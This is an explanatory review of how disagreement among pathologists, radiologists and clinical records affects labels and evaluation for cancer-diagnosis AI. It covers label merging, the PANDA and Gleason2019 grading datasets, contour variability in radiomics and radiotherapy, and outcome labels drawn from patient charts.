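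The method also needs a lot of data. With six categories (benign and the five grade groups), it must estimate 30 error rates for each reader, or 180 for six readers, and the estimates for rare grades depend on very few cases. *RaLMPH* (Hong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a related model, GLAD, which estimates each reader's ability and each case's difficulty. The test used six pathologists' labels for 698 slides of colon polyps and similar growths. When the researchers dropped readers at random, GLAD's results got much worse, while majority voting and soft labels held up.

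### When readers share a bias

Multiplying the readers' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. Pathologists who trained together or follow the same local custom break that assumption. The algorithm can then overestimate their accuracy as well as count one opinion twice, because it has no true labels and estimates accuracy only from agreement between readers.

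If one specialist and two generalists grade a dataset, and both generalists habitually score Gleason 7 tumours as 6, the algorithm may estimate that the generalists are accurate and the specialist overgrades, because the generalists agree with each other. This example is realistic, since generalists in the Georgia study often graded Gleason 7 tumours too low. The algorithm then gives the wrong merged label a high probability, which is arguably worse than a two-to-one vote, where the split at least shows that the label is doubtful.

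If all the readers share a habit that leads them to the same wrong label, comparing their labels will not reveal the error, and adding readers with the same habit will only make the label look more certain. Detecting the error takes evidence from outside the group, such as another stain, the opinions of pathologists from elsewhere or the patient's later course.

Difficult cases cause a milder version of the same problem. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the Dawid-Skene model does not account for how hard each case is. Good readers tend to miss the same faint HER2 stain, so their errors cluster in borderline cases, where a calculated probability of 0.99 may be too high.

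### STAPLE and the Gleason2019 dataset

When readers draw outlines, developers often merge them with STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation), which Warfield, Zou and Wells published in 2004. *Improved Estimation of Cardiac Function Parameters* describes how STAPLE estimates a merged outline together with each reader's sensitivity (the share of the true area that the reader included) and specificity (the share of the rest that they left out), and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. The result is a probability for each pixel, so someone has to choose a cut-off. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used 0.95, and a lower value would have produced larger "true" outlines from the same drawings.

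The organisers of Gleason2019, a public competition in grading prostate cancer, used STAPLE to set the reference. They also released the separate drawings of six pathologists for 244 small tissue cores, with three to six drawings per core. In *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology*, Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker merged these drawings using STAPLE, a majority vote, and a vote that weighted each expert by average agreement with the others. They also compared each expert with a STAPLE consensus built only from the other experts' drawings. The figures below are unweighted kappas for the grade group of each core.

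| Expert | Usable drawings | STAPLE | Majority vote | Weighted vote | STAPLE without that expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.445 | 0.402 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.431 |
| 3 | 186 | 0.709 | 0.760 | 0.769 | 0.647 |
| 4 | 235 | 0.679 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 244 | 0.711 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.578 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.666 | 0.650 | 0.697 | 0.463 |

The merging rule changed the ranking of the experts. Expert 4 agreed with the consensus more closely than Expert 6 under STAPLE but less closely under the weighted vote, and Expert 1 ranked last under STAPLE but second to last under the majority vote. These changes were small, and some involved experts with few drawings.

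Leaving each expert out of the consensus had a larger effect. An algorithm with a kappa of 0.60 against STAPLE would rank below four of the six experts in the third column but above five of them in the last. A paper's choice of column could therefore change whether it reports that its algorithm did worse or better than most experts. The last column is the fairer comparison because it measures each expert, like the algorithm, against a consensus they had no part in making.

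The rule for turning a drawing into a grade group mattered just as much. Foucart and colleagues first counted the two most common patterns, however small the second one was. When they used the same drawings but ignored the second pattern unless it covered at least half the area of the first, Expert 5's average agreement with the other experts rose from 0.36 to 0.54.

They also found faults that no merging rule can reliably repair. In 185 of the 1,171 drawings, some outlines weren't properly closed, so glands that the expert had meant to grade counted as background. One expert made most of these 185 drawings. Another team had published work that used only the drawings of Expert 1, the outlier of the group, as ground truth.

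### PANDA

The largest test of these choices in prostate cancer is PANDA, a 2020 competition in which 1,290 developers trained algorithms to assign Gleason grade groups to biopsies. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, selected 15 teams and ran their algorithms on sets of biopsies the teams had never seen, with labels that came from different sources in different sets.

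| Set | Biopsies | Who set the reference | Algorithms' average quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Netherlands | 5,160 | Routine pathology reports from Radboud | – |
| Training, Sweden | 5,456 | One uropathologist | – |
| Internal validation | 545 | Three uropathologists for Dutch cases, four for Swedish | 0.931 |
| External validation, US | 741 | Panel of six: two read each case, a third settled disagreements | 0.862 |
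| External validation, Europe | 330 | One uropathologist | 0.868 |

The training labels didn't come from a panel, because panel review of more than 10,000 biopsies wasn't feasible. The earlier Radboud study gives an idea of how noisy the Dutch labels were. Bulten and colleagues extracted labels for the test biopsies from the original reports, as they had for the training set, and compared them with the consensus of three experts. The grade group matched in 72.0% of cases, with a quadratic kappa of 0.853. More than a quarter of the labels were therefore wrong by the panel's standard, although the high kappa suggests that most of the errors were small. Some errors had nothing to do with judgement, since a brief report could leave it unclear which score belonged to which biopsy.

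A model trained on such labels nevertheless reached a kappa of 0.918 against the consensus, higher than the labels' own agreement with it. One would expect this if many of the label errors were random and partly cancelled out over thousands of biopsies. The PANDA teams had the same advantage, and several also removed or changed training labels that looked wrong.

The PANDA algorithms agreed with the internal panels at a kappa of 0.931, close to the 0.926 between pairs of panel members on a subset of the cases. Agreement was lower on the external data, but differences in grading habits between American and European uropathologists explain little of the drop. When Bulten and colleagues had each group grade some of the other's cases, majority votes of the European and American experts agreed with the other continent's reference at 0.939 and 0.943. Most of the algorithms' errors came from calling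 benign tissue grade group 1. The representative algorithm correctly identified 92.9% of benign biopsies in the internal set but only 75.2% in the American one, probably because the slides looked different and the teams had set their cut-offs on European data.

The European external result needs more caution. The patients and laboratory were new to the algorithms, but the uropathologist who set the reference had also labelled the Swedish half of the training data. The 0.868 therefore partly measures how well the algorithms had learned one person's grading. His close agreement with other experts on the internal set reduces this concern, and the American result doesn't depend on his grading.

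The algorithms' lead over general pathologists also varied with the setting. On 70 Dutch cases, the algorithms scored 0.876 and the pathologists 0.765. On 237 American cases, the scores were 0.828 and 0.820, which is no real difference. The algorithms had trained on biopsies from the Dutch hospital, which may explain part of their lead there.

### Keeping the disagreement

All the methods so far end in one answer, and a developer can skip that step in training. If four of six pathologists call a slide cancer, a hard label pushes the model towards 100% cancer and a soft label pushes it towards 67%. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, already allows this:

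H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of readers who chose category k and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The penalty is lowest when the two match.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on three non-medical tasks: judging logical relations between sentences, rating politeness, and classifying everyday photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the logical relations task and made no clear difference to accuracy on the other two. On all three tasks, soft labels brought the model's probabilities closer to the spread of human answers.

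Evidence from cancer pathology suggests that the benefit of soft labels over majority votes depends on how much the readers disagree. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* introduced GleasonXAI, a model that explains its grade by marking features such as poorly formed glands. Three pathologists marked these features in each of 1,015 tissue images. Majority voting produced no winner for 13.6% of the tissue pixels, so models trained on majority votes could not use those pixels. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas, and averaged it over the Gleason patterns. Among models that learned the features with cross-entropy, soft labels gave 0.625 and majority votes 0.168. When models learned the Gleason patterns directly, soft and hard labels performed about equally well.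 Pathologists agree much more on patterns than on features, and majority voting produced no winner for only 2.5% of the pixels.

Hong and colleagues found smaller differences on their colon slides. Soft labels beat majority votes by 0.3 percentage points of accuracy with one type of model and by 3.2 with another, but neither gap was larger than the variation between runs. Soft labels are unlikely to help much when readers mostly agree.

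Singh and colleagues go further and argue that, where people legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is itself the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of it. This is convincing for politeness, which depends entirely on what people think, but whether a tumour spreads does not depend on the panel's opinion. If 60% of pathologists call a lesion cancer, it does not follow that the patient has a 60% chance of having cancer, or of dying from it, and any bias the pathologists share would also affect the soft label. Soft labels from small panels are also crude. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation* that a 1–1 split and a 3–3 split both give 50%, although the split among six readers is much better evidence that a case is contentious.

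An oncologist must ultimately choose whether to treat a patient, but the need for one decision is a poor reason to keep only the majority label, because nobody can then distinguish a unanimous panel from a divided one. GleasonXAI was still scored largely against majority labels, and it displayed only the most likely feature at each point, which hides any minority view the model has learned. A model can learn from the full spread of opinion, and the clinic can choose a cut-off afterwards according to the harm of each mistake. A service that screens biopsies before a pathologist sees them would set a low cut-off to avoid missing cancers, while a tool that worked alone would need a higher one.

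### Does cancer diagnosis have a right answer?

All these methods assume that a right answer exists. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that early cancer has no right answer, at least not under the microscope. A pathologist judges how the cells look on one day, but patients care whether the tumour will cause symptoms or kill them. Some lesions that meet the definition of cancer would never have done any harm, and finding them is called overdiagnosis. A model trained on pathologists' labels learns the same definition, and because the model makes reading images faster and cheaper, doctors may order more tests and find more harmless lesions.

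The Miami Herald article *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment* proposes that a diverse panel sort each training biopsy into one of three groups: all say cancer, all say not cancer, or the panel disagrees. Patients in the third group might then consider less invasive treatment.

The proposal is sensible, but the size of the middle group depends on the size of the panel. If each reader independently calls a lesion cancer with probability 0.9, a panel of three is unanimous 73% of the time and a panel of eight only 43%. In the German melanoma study, all eight experts agreed on just over half of the lesions, so a rule requiring unanimity would have put the rest in the middle group, though some of the disagreements were only about the type of melanoma. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions*, which discusses the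 idea for melanoma, warns that oversimplified categories might hide new insights into the disease. It lists other ways to make a diagnosis more certain, including clinical photographs, extra slides, newer stains and molecular tests. These can settle what kind of lesion it is, but most of them don't show directly whether it would have harmed the patient.

A more direct response is to train on patient outcomes. *Harnessing machine learning to predict prostate cancer survival* describes a model that Pinckaers and colleagues trained on whether prostate cancer came back after surgery. Among men with the same Gleason score, each one-unit rise in the model's score multiplied the odds of recurrence by 3.3. In 204 patients at another hospital, a one-unit rise tripled the rate of recurrence, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 8.3. The images apparently contained information about recurrence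 that the pathologists' grades did not capture.

Outcomes are also imperfect labels because they take years to arrive, the records contain errors, and treatment changes them. A man with a high-grade tumour is likely to get more aggressive treatment, and if it cures him, his record shows no relapse. A model trained on that record may learn that his dangerous tumour was harmless. *Longitudinal outcome prediction of prostate cancer patients on active surveillance* (Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this by studying men whose doctors were monitoring low-grade cancers instead of treating them at once. But doctors chose those men because their tumours looked mild, so the results may not apply to other patients.

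Patient outcomes can also be used to check a model that learned from opinions. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* describes a plan to test whether men with higher AI-assigned grades are more likely to die of prostate cancer. Until such results exist, researchers can follow *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), which recommends reporting "agreement" instead of "accuracy" when the reference is neither a widely accepted gold standard nor a close proxy for the clinical outcome. PANDA did not compare its algorithms' grades with patient outcomes, so its score of 0.862 measures how closely those grades matched those of a panel of six uropathologists.

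## Drawing tumour boundaries

A contour is an outline that a clinician draws around a tumour or an organ on a scan, usually slice by slice. It labels every point in the image as inside or outside, so two clinicians who agree on the diagnosis can still disagree about thousands of points. Cancer centres need contours mainly for radiotherapy. Researchers also use them for radiomics, which means computing numerical features from the region inside the contour.

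A radiotherapy plan starts from the gross tumour volume, the cancer that the radiation oncologist can see on the scan. She adds a margin, and often nearby lymph nodes, to include cancer too small to see. A few more millimetres allow for movement and imprecise positioning, and the plan aims to give this whole target its prescribed dose. She also outlines organs to spare, such as the spinal cord. If the first outline is too small, part of the tumour may get too little radiation. According to *Quality of Life, Toxicity and Unmet Needs in Nasopharyngeal Cancer Survivors*, outlines that are too large attract less notice because the treatment may control the cancer while leaving survivors with unnecessary side effects.

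In radiomics, a program measures the outlined region in hundreds or thousands of ways. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025) sorts these measurements, called features, into three main types: shape (such as volume), intensity (such as average brightness) and texture (how bright and dark points are arranged). A selection step then discards most of the features, and a model uses the rest to predict, for instance, whether a lump is benign. Redrawing the contour can change any of these features.

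### Overlap and distance

For two contours, A and B, the Dice coefficient (the 0-to-1 measure of overlap) is:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the volumes inside the two contours and |A ∩ B| is the volume they share.

Boundary distance measures how far apart the edges of two outlines are. For each point on one edge, a program measures the distance to the nearest point on the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances in either direction. Because one stray mark can determine it, researchers often report the 95th percentile instead, which ignores the largest 5% of distances.

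If one reader outlines a spherical tumour with a radius of 10 mm and another draws the edge 1 mm further out everywhere, the second outline encloses 33% more volume, because volume grows with the cube of the radius (1.1³ = 1.33). The Dice coefficient between the two outlines is 2 / (1 + 1.33) = 0.86. For a tumour with a radius of 5 mm, the same 1 mm difference adds 73% to the volume and lowers Dice to 0.73. A Dice of 0.73 can therefore result from a small boundary difference on a small tumour or a larger one on a large tumour, which makes average Dice a poor way to compare studies whose tumours differ in size.

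### How a millimetre reaches a risk score

If the same two tumours were in a lung, the extra millimetre would take in a shell of lung and lower the average brightness inside the outline. CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1,000. The tumour might be 40 HU and the lung around it −800 HU.

Suppose also that a model predicts relapse from volume alone, and that its predicted odds rise in proportion to volume. A patient with a 30% risk has odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.33 gives 0.57, a risk of 36%, and multiplying them by 1.73 gives 0.74, a risk of 43%.

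| | 10 mm radius drawn as 11 mm | 5 mm radius drawn as 6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | +33% | +73% |
| Dice coefficient | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Share of the outline that is normal lung | 25% | 42% |
| Average brightness | from 40 to −169 HU | from 40 to −314 HU |
| Predicted risk of relapse | from 30% to 36% | from 30% to 43% |

If doctors offer extra treatment when the risk is above 40%, whether the patient with the smaller tumour gets it depends on who drew the outline. Software can limit the brightness error by ignoring points too dark to be tumour, but a volume computed from the whole outline will still be wrong.

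### Feature stability at three tumour sites

Three experienced radiation oncologists independently contoured 33 tumours on CT, 11 at each of three sites, and a program computed 1,404 features from each contour. A feature counted as stable if its intraclass correlation between the oncologists was above 0.8.

| Tumour | Median Dice (range) | Stable features | Groups of correlated stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
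| Non-small cell lung cancer | 0.86 (0.57–0.90) | 90% | 14 |
| Head and neck cancer | 0.72 (0.21–0.89) | 59% | 6 |
| Pleural mesothelioma | 0.26 (0–0.90) | 36% | 6 |

The more closely the readers agreed on the outline, the more features were stable. Agreement was lowest for mesothelioma because it spreads irregularly over the lining of the lung, often skipping areas. In at least one mesothelioma case, two readers' contours did not overlap at all. The last column helps in interpreting the large percentages. More than 1,200 lung features were stable, but so many were near-copies of each other that they formed only 14 distinct groups.

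Volume was the only shape feature that was stable at all three sites. The intraclass correlation depends on how much patients differ, and tumours vary so much in size that a 33% error, as in the example of the spheres, hardly changes their order. An error that large can still move a patient across a treatment threshold, so a stable feature may be unsafe to use for an individual. The study's version of the correlation also ignores constant differences between readers, so a reader who always drew larger outlines than the others would not have lowered it.

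All three oncologists worked at one institution and would probably agree less with colleagues elsewhere. Their team recommended that each institution test its own readers on the tumour type in question before linking features to patient outcomes. *Comparative Multicentric Evaluation of Inter-Observer Variability in Manual and Automatic Segmentation* cites work with 11 observers which concluded that even two or three may be too few to show the full range of variation.

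### Dropping features, averaging them or mixing readers

The obvious remedy is to drop every feature whose value changes with the radiologist who drew the outline. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Value of handcrafted and deep radiomic features*, compared this approach with six other ways of training a model. Two radiologists separately outlined the prostate on MRI scans of 181 men, and the models predicted which men had a cancer with a Gleason score of 7 or more. The figures below are for 58 men held back for testing, with one of the two radiologists' outlines chosen at random for each man. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a man with such a cancer above a man without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

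| Features used in training | AUC |
|---|---|
| First radiologist's outlines | 0.784 |
| Second radiologist's outlines | 0.819 |
| A random choice of radiologist for each man | 0.819 |
| Average of the two radiologists' features | 0.775 |
| Area inside either outline | 0.783 |
| Area inside both outlines | 0.643 |
| Stable features only | 0.754 |

Dropping unstable features did worse than mixing the readers, and the difference between the two models' decisions was statistically significant. A stable feature may have nothing to do with how aggressive a cancer is, and one that varies with the reader can still be informative.

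Another drawback of averaging is that the model trains on less noisy features than a clinic with one reader will supply. If two readers' errors are independent, averaging their features halves the variance of the error. Choosing a reader at random gives the model the same kind of variation in training as in use, and takes no more work than averaging once both readers have drawn their outlines.

However, the case for mixing readers is weaker than the table suggests. The mixed-reader model was not significantly better than the model based on either radiologist alone. Only 19 of the 58 test patients had a significant cancer, and at the chosen cut-offs the mixed-reader model found 16 and the first radiologist's model found 15, with the same number of false alarms. The two models with the lowest AUCs also used a different algorithm from the other five, which may explain part of the gap. The result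 is a good reason not to discard unstable features automatically, but it doesn't establish which alternative is best.

Researchers can also choose a region that is easier to outline. Rodrigues, Santinha and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Prostate Cancer Disease Aggressiveness Using Bi-Parametric Mri Radiomics*, found that features of the whole prostate were more stable and gave better predictions than features of the suspicious lesion inside it.

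### What the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative standardises

Two programs can calculate different feature values from the same contour. For example, the value for sphericity, which measures how close a shape is to a ball, depends on the formula the programmer chooses. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), an independent international collaboration, tries to remove these differences. Its reference manual, *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016), gives names and definitions for features, a general sequence of processing steps and guidelines for reporting studies.

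IBSI has also published the correct feature values for two test images, an artificial one and a CT scan, so developers can check their software against them. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes using Image Biomarkers Standardization Initiative* (2020) used these images to compare programs. *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics* (2020), a second part of the project, covers filters, which smooth an image or bring out its edges before the software measures its features.

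This standardises the calculations made after the contour is drawn. It doesn't determine where the tumour's edge is, make different scanners produce the same image, or show that a feature predicts anything. If a fully compliant program is given the looser outline of the 10 mm tumour, it will calculate the outline's volume correctly, but that volume will be 33% larger than the tumour's.

IBSI also lets researchers choose their own filters. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* reports that nobody knows which filters to apply, or whether filtering helps, so researchers apply many in parallel. This produces more features than patients, and some will appear to predict the outcome by chance. The review adds that some programs do not comply with the standard and that even standardised features can differ somewhat. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*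 reports that feature values still vary substantially with scanner settings, contouring and software, and that few clinics use radiomics routinely.

### Training a model on imperfect contours

Contours are also the training labels for segmentation models, which draw outlines automatically. To test how much labelling error such a model tolerates, LaBella, Kop and colleagues (2026), in *Importance of the Quality of Annotation*, took 119 prostate MRI scans outlined by one expert and deliberately added errors to the 72 outlines used for training. On each slice, they moved the edge outwards, moved it inwards or left it unchanged, with equal probability. They made ten versions of the training set, with shifts of 1 to 10 mm, trained a model on each, and tested them on 24 scans with the original outlines.

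| Size of shift | Dice between spoiled versions of the same outline | Model's Dice on the test scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| 1 mm | 0.967 | 0.919 |
| 3 mm | 0.885 | 0.911 |
| 5 mm | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| 6 mm | 0.778 | 0.884 |
| 10 mm | 0.654 | 0.856 |

Even at 10 mm, the model's outlines were much closer to the expert's than the spoiled outlines were to each other. The drop was statistically significant from 6 mm upwards, and LaBella and colleagues conclude that models tolerate errors of up to 5 mm. That threshold is uncertain, because with 24 test scans a small but real loss at 5 mm could easily fail to reach significance. The 7 mm model also beat the 6 mm model (0.897 against 0.884), which suggests that chance differences between training runs were about as large as some of the effects.

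The design also favoured the models, because the errors were symmetrical. Points just inside and just outside the true edge kept their correct label two times out of three. The most common label near the edge was therefore right however large the shift, and a model with enough scans could average out the errors. If every reader drew the prostate 5 mm too wide, all the labels in that band would be wrong and more scans would not help. The team also chose the best version of each model using the expert's clean outlines, which a developer with only noisy labels would not have.

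Expert readers can differ systematically in where they draw boundaries. *Label-set impact on deep learning-based prostate segmentation on MRI* (Meglič, Sunoqrot and colleagues, 2023) used 198 scans that two expert teams had each outlined. The teams' whole-prostate outlines had a median Dice of 0.891, and the 95th-percentile boundary distance was 7.4 mm. The researchers trained one model on each team's outlines and ran both on 233 scans from a Norwegian hospital. The first model's outlines were typically 6.7% larger than the hospital's own, and the second model's were typically 3.7% smaller.

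The difference matters because doctors divide a man's prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level by his prostate volume to help judge his risk of cancer. For a man with a PSA of 6 and a 40 ml prostate, the result is 0.150. With those typical errors, it would be 0.141 using the first model and 0.156 using the second, on opposite sides of a 0.15 cut-off.

In a further test on 50 of the scans, models each trained on one team's outlines agreed with each other better than the teams did. Training had apparently averaged out much of the random variation but kept some of each team's habits. Each model also scored higher against outlines from the team whose work it was trained on, so a model's Dice score depends partly on whose outlines are used as the reference.

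A model doesn't always reduce disagreement, though. *Towards clinical implementation of automated segmentation of vestibular schwannomas* measured how much human readers differed on the volume of vestibular schwannomas, benign tumours of the balance nerve, then added an AI model as an extra reader. Disagreement increased sharply with a model trained at one centre and slightly with one trained at several.

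### Radiotherapy quality and survival

The best-known evidence that poor radiotherapy plans harm patients comes from TROG 02.02, an international trial that tested whether adding the drug tirapazamine to radiotherapy and chemotherapy helped patients with advanced head and neck cancer. After treatment, reviewers found that 25.4% of patients had plans that broke the trial's rules. In a second review, reviewers judged that about half of these plans, covering 12% of all patients, had faults likely to seriously reduce control of the tumour.

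The reviewers then compared patients who had received at least 60 gray, which excluded those who had stopped early. After two years, 50% of the 87 patients whose plans had major faults were alive, compared with 70% of the 502 whose plans had followed the rules from the start. The proportions free of recurrence in the head and neck were 54% and 78%. Ding, Bradford and colleagues (2022), in *Radiation Oncology*, argue that the poor plans made it impossible to tell whether tirapazamine worked.

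Patients were not randomly assigned to good or bad plans, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The faults were unrelated to tumour stage, which makes it less likely that the sickest patients were simply the hardest to plan for. But major faults affected 29.8% of patients at centres that enrolled fewer than five people and 5.4% at centres that enrolled 20 or more. Small centres may also have been worse at managing side effects or chemotherapy. Ding and colleagues add that patients whose doctors corrected the plan after treatment began did worse than those whose plans passed at first review. If the corrections came promptly, a few days on a faulty plan seem too short to explain much of that difference.

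Other trials support this less clearly. A meta-analysis described in Montefiore Einstein's *Radiation Therapy Protocol Deviations in Clinical Trials Associated with Treatment Failure* (2012) linked departures from the radiotherapy protocol to a 75% increase in progression and death. *The Impact of Clinical Trial Quality Assurance on Outcome* (Zhong, Men and colleagues, 2019) found that, among 767 patients from another head and neck trial, contour scores were related to tumour control but not to survival. However, only 46 patients had unacceptable tumour contours, and the scores were subjective. *Protocol compliance in a multicentric phase III trial* (de Leeuw, Giralt and colleagues, 2024) found no significant relation between following the experimental treatment plan and tumour control in a trial of adaptive radiotherapy.

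Most of these studies combine errors in the contour with errors in the dose. Corry, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the TROG 12.01 randomised trial*, examined the contours more directly. They reviewed the nine patients, out of 182, whose cancer had returned in the head or neck, and found major violations in four. In each, the outline had missed tumour or the margin around it was too tight. One of the four had passed an earlier review, so the reviewers also disagreed. The new review covered only patients with recurrences, so it can't show how often the same reviewer would have found such faults in patients who were cured.

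Smaller differences in contours may do little harm. *The impact of contour variation on tumour control probability in anal cancer* reports that when nine Australian centres outlined the same patient's tumour, the calculated chance of controlling it did not differ significantly between the resulting plans. The calculation covered one patient and only minor deviations, and the differences between plans grew when the researchers assumed more tumour cells or a lower dose. An abstract from ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, describes 25 contours that doctors in a British trial had left uncorrected without a recorded reason. Only two affected whether the plan met the trial's dose targets.

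Checking contours before treatment brings them closer to the protocol. Alyamani, Abrunhosa-Branquinho and colleagues (2025), in *Radiotherapy quality assurance of the prospective randomised EORTC-1219/DAHANCA-29 trial*, report that reviewers accepted 69% of contours at first submission and 93% after feedback. But they say the effect of the unacceptable contours on patients remains uncertain.

TROG 02.02 assessed plans made by clinicians, so it isn't direct evidence on whether AI contours help or harm patients. It gives good reason to check AI contours for missed tumour, but it doesn't show that a higher Dice score means longer survival. Suppose a model outlines a 40 ml throat tumour perfectly but misses a cancerous lymph node 8 mm across. Its Dice coefficient is above 0.99. The node makes up only about 3% of the true boundary, so the 95th-percentile distance is zero, which is a perfect score.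 The plan may still give the node too little radiation to kill the cancer in it.

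## Taking labels from clinical records

Models that predict how patients will fare need labels such as whether the cancer came back. Developers usually take these from notes, scan reports and bills that hospital staff wrote for other purposes. Aaron Cohen, head of oncology research at the data company Flatiron Health, says in Borfitz's *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (2025) that clinicians document a cancer's progression mainly for billing and to justify their decisions. The entries may contradict each other or be missing. An abstractor, often a nurse or a cancer registrar, reads the chart and turns it into values in a table.

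| Outcome | Who usually records it | When | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Oncologist, then a registrar | Around diagnosis, as results arrive | A provisional stage stays in the record |
| Treatment response | Radiologist or oncologist | At follow-up scans | The report says "improved" and gives no measurements |
| Date of progression | Oncologist, or independent radiologists in a trial | At the first scan or visit after the tumour grows | The visit schedule sets the date |
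| Side-effect grade | Oncologist, nurse or trial staff | At visits | Nobody records a mild or late effect |
| Performance status | Oncologist or nurse | Before treatment and at visits | Someone copies an old score into a new note |
| Cause of death | Doctor who certifies the death | After death, often outside the cancer centre | The certificate names pneumonia and omits the cancer |

### Stage, copied notes and billing codes

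Stage describes how far a cancer has spread at diagnosis, and the recorded stage can change within weeks as results come in. A label taken from the first note may be a guess, and one taken from the last note may describe the cancer after it returned. Rounding tumour measurements can also affect the stage. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study of kidney cancer in which far more measurements than expected ended in 0 or 5. A 4 cm limit separates two stages of small kidney tumours, so rounding 4.2 cm down to 4 cm can put a tumour in the lower one.

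Doctors often begin a note by copying the previous one. The phrase "no evidence of recurrence" can therefore stay in a chart after a scan has shown a recurrence, and five copies of it can look like five separate confirmations.

Billing codes are easier to collect than notes, but a code may only show that a doctor ordered a test to rule out a diagnosis. Coders also disagree with each other. Cabitza and colleagues describe a test in which three professionals coded the same research forms using the same terminology and instructions. All three chose the same core concept 33% of the time and three different ones 23% of the time.

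### Two readings of the same lung scans

Many trials judge response and progression by RECIST 1.1, a set of rules for measuring tumours on scans. A radiologist chooses up to five target tumours and adds their diameters. A fall of at least 30% from the starting total is a partial response. Progression is a rise of at least 20% and at least 5 mm from the smallest total so far, clear growth in other tumours, or a new tumour.

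In *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?*, Beaumont and Iannessi (2023) analysed five lung cancer trials with 1,724 patients. Two radiologists independently read each patient's scans.

| What the two readers reported | Patients on whom they differed | Range across the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the cancer progressed | 21.0% | 16.5–26.1% |
| Date of progression | 41.0% | 33.7–47.7% |
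| Best response | 28.8% | 26.8–33.7% |
| Date of first response | 48.8% | 44.6–55.6% |

The figures for dates include patients in whom only one reader saw the event. Only one reader saw progression in 21.0% of patients, and both saw it but dated it differently in another 20.0%. A developer who needs reliable labels would therefore do better to predict whether a cancer progressed during the trial than when it progressed.

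All the readers used the same software, so their disagreements came from their choices and measurements. In 36% to 58% of patients, depending on the trial, they picked at least some of their target tumours in different organs. Small differences in measurement can also change the recorded date of progression. If the smallest total so far is 50 mm, a total of 60 mm counts as progression. A reader who measures 61 mm declares progression, while one who measures 59 mm may wait for the next scan, 6 to 12 weeks later in these trials.

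When the readers disagreed on an outcome that mattered to the trial, a third radiologist chose between them. A developer who receives only the final date can't tell that they disagreed. Using a second reader only for patients whose readers were likely to disagree would save money, but Beaumont and Iannessi's models, which used the readers' assessments of the first scan, predicted disagreement poorly, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.62.

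Even when both readers agree, they know only that the tumour crossed the threshold for progression some time after the previous scan. If it is equally likely to do so at any time between scans, the recorded date will be three weeks late on average with scans every six weeks, and six weeks late with scans every 12. A hospital that scans every 12 weeks will therefore appear to delay progression by three weeks more than one that scans every six.

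Flatiron defines progression in routine records differently from trials. It counts progression only if a treating clinician confirms it, because a radiologist may never have met the patient. A developer who pools Flatiron's data with trial data is mixing two reference standards in a single label.

### Performance status and side effects

Performance status is a rating of how well a patient manages daily life. On the ECOG scale, 0 means fully active, 4 means completely confined to a bed or chair, and 5 means dead. Doctors use it to decide who is fit for chemotherapy or a trial, and developers often feed it into models that predict survival.

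*Prognostic value of performance status assessed by patients themselves, nurses, and oncologists* (Ando, Ando and colleagues, 2001) compared ratings of 206 inpatients with advanced lung cancer. Weighted kappa was 0.63 between oncologists and nurses and 0.53 between oncologists and patients. The oncologists gave the healthiest ratings. If one hospital's database holds oncologists' scores and another's holds nurses' scores, the first hospital's patients will look fitter, relative to the second's, than they are.

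Studies conflict on how closely professionals agree when scoring performance status. *Performance status score* describes one study in which two oncologists' ECOG scores for 209 patients had a correlation of 0.91, and another in which three oncologists had only moderate agreement beyond chance. The choice of measure may partly explain this, since a correlation ignores any constant difference between two raters. In *The Functionality Assessment Flowchart (FAF)*, two observers' ECOG scores had a correlation of 0.89 but matched exactly for only 67% of 79 patients.

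The same observers agreed on 49% of patients using the older Karnofsky scale, which has more steps and so more room for disagreement. When they followed a flowchart instead, they agreed on 78%. Agreement was significantly higher than with Karnofsky but not significantly higher than with ECOG, so the case for replacing the ECOG scale is weak.

Clinicians grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (fatal), commonly using criteria from the US National Cancer Institute. Patients who visit more often have more chances to report one, and a late effect, such as osteoradionecrosis (the death of part of the jawbone after radiotherapy), may appear after the abstractor has finished. Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RadOnc-GPT*, gave a large language model the records of 233 patients with head and neck cancer. Its answers differed from physicians' earlier labels in 36 patients. An oncologist re-examined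 those 36 and judged the earlier label wrong in 25, mainly because the information behind it was out of date or wrongly documented.

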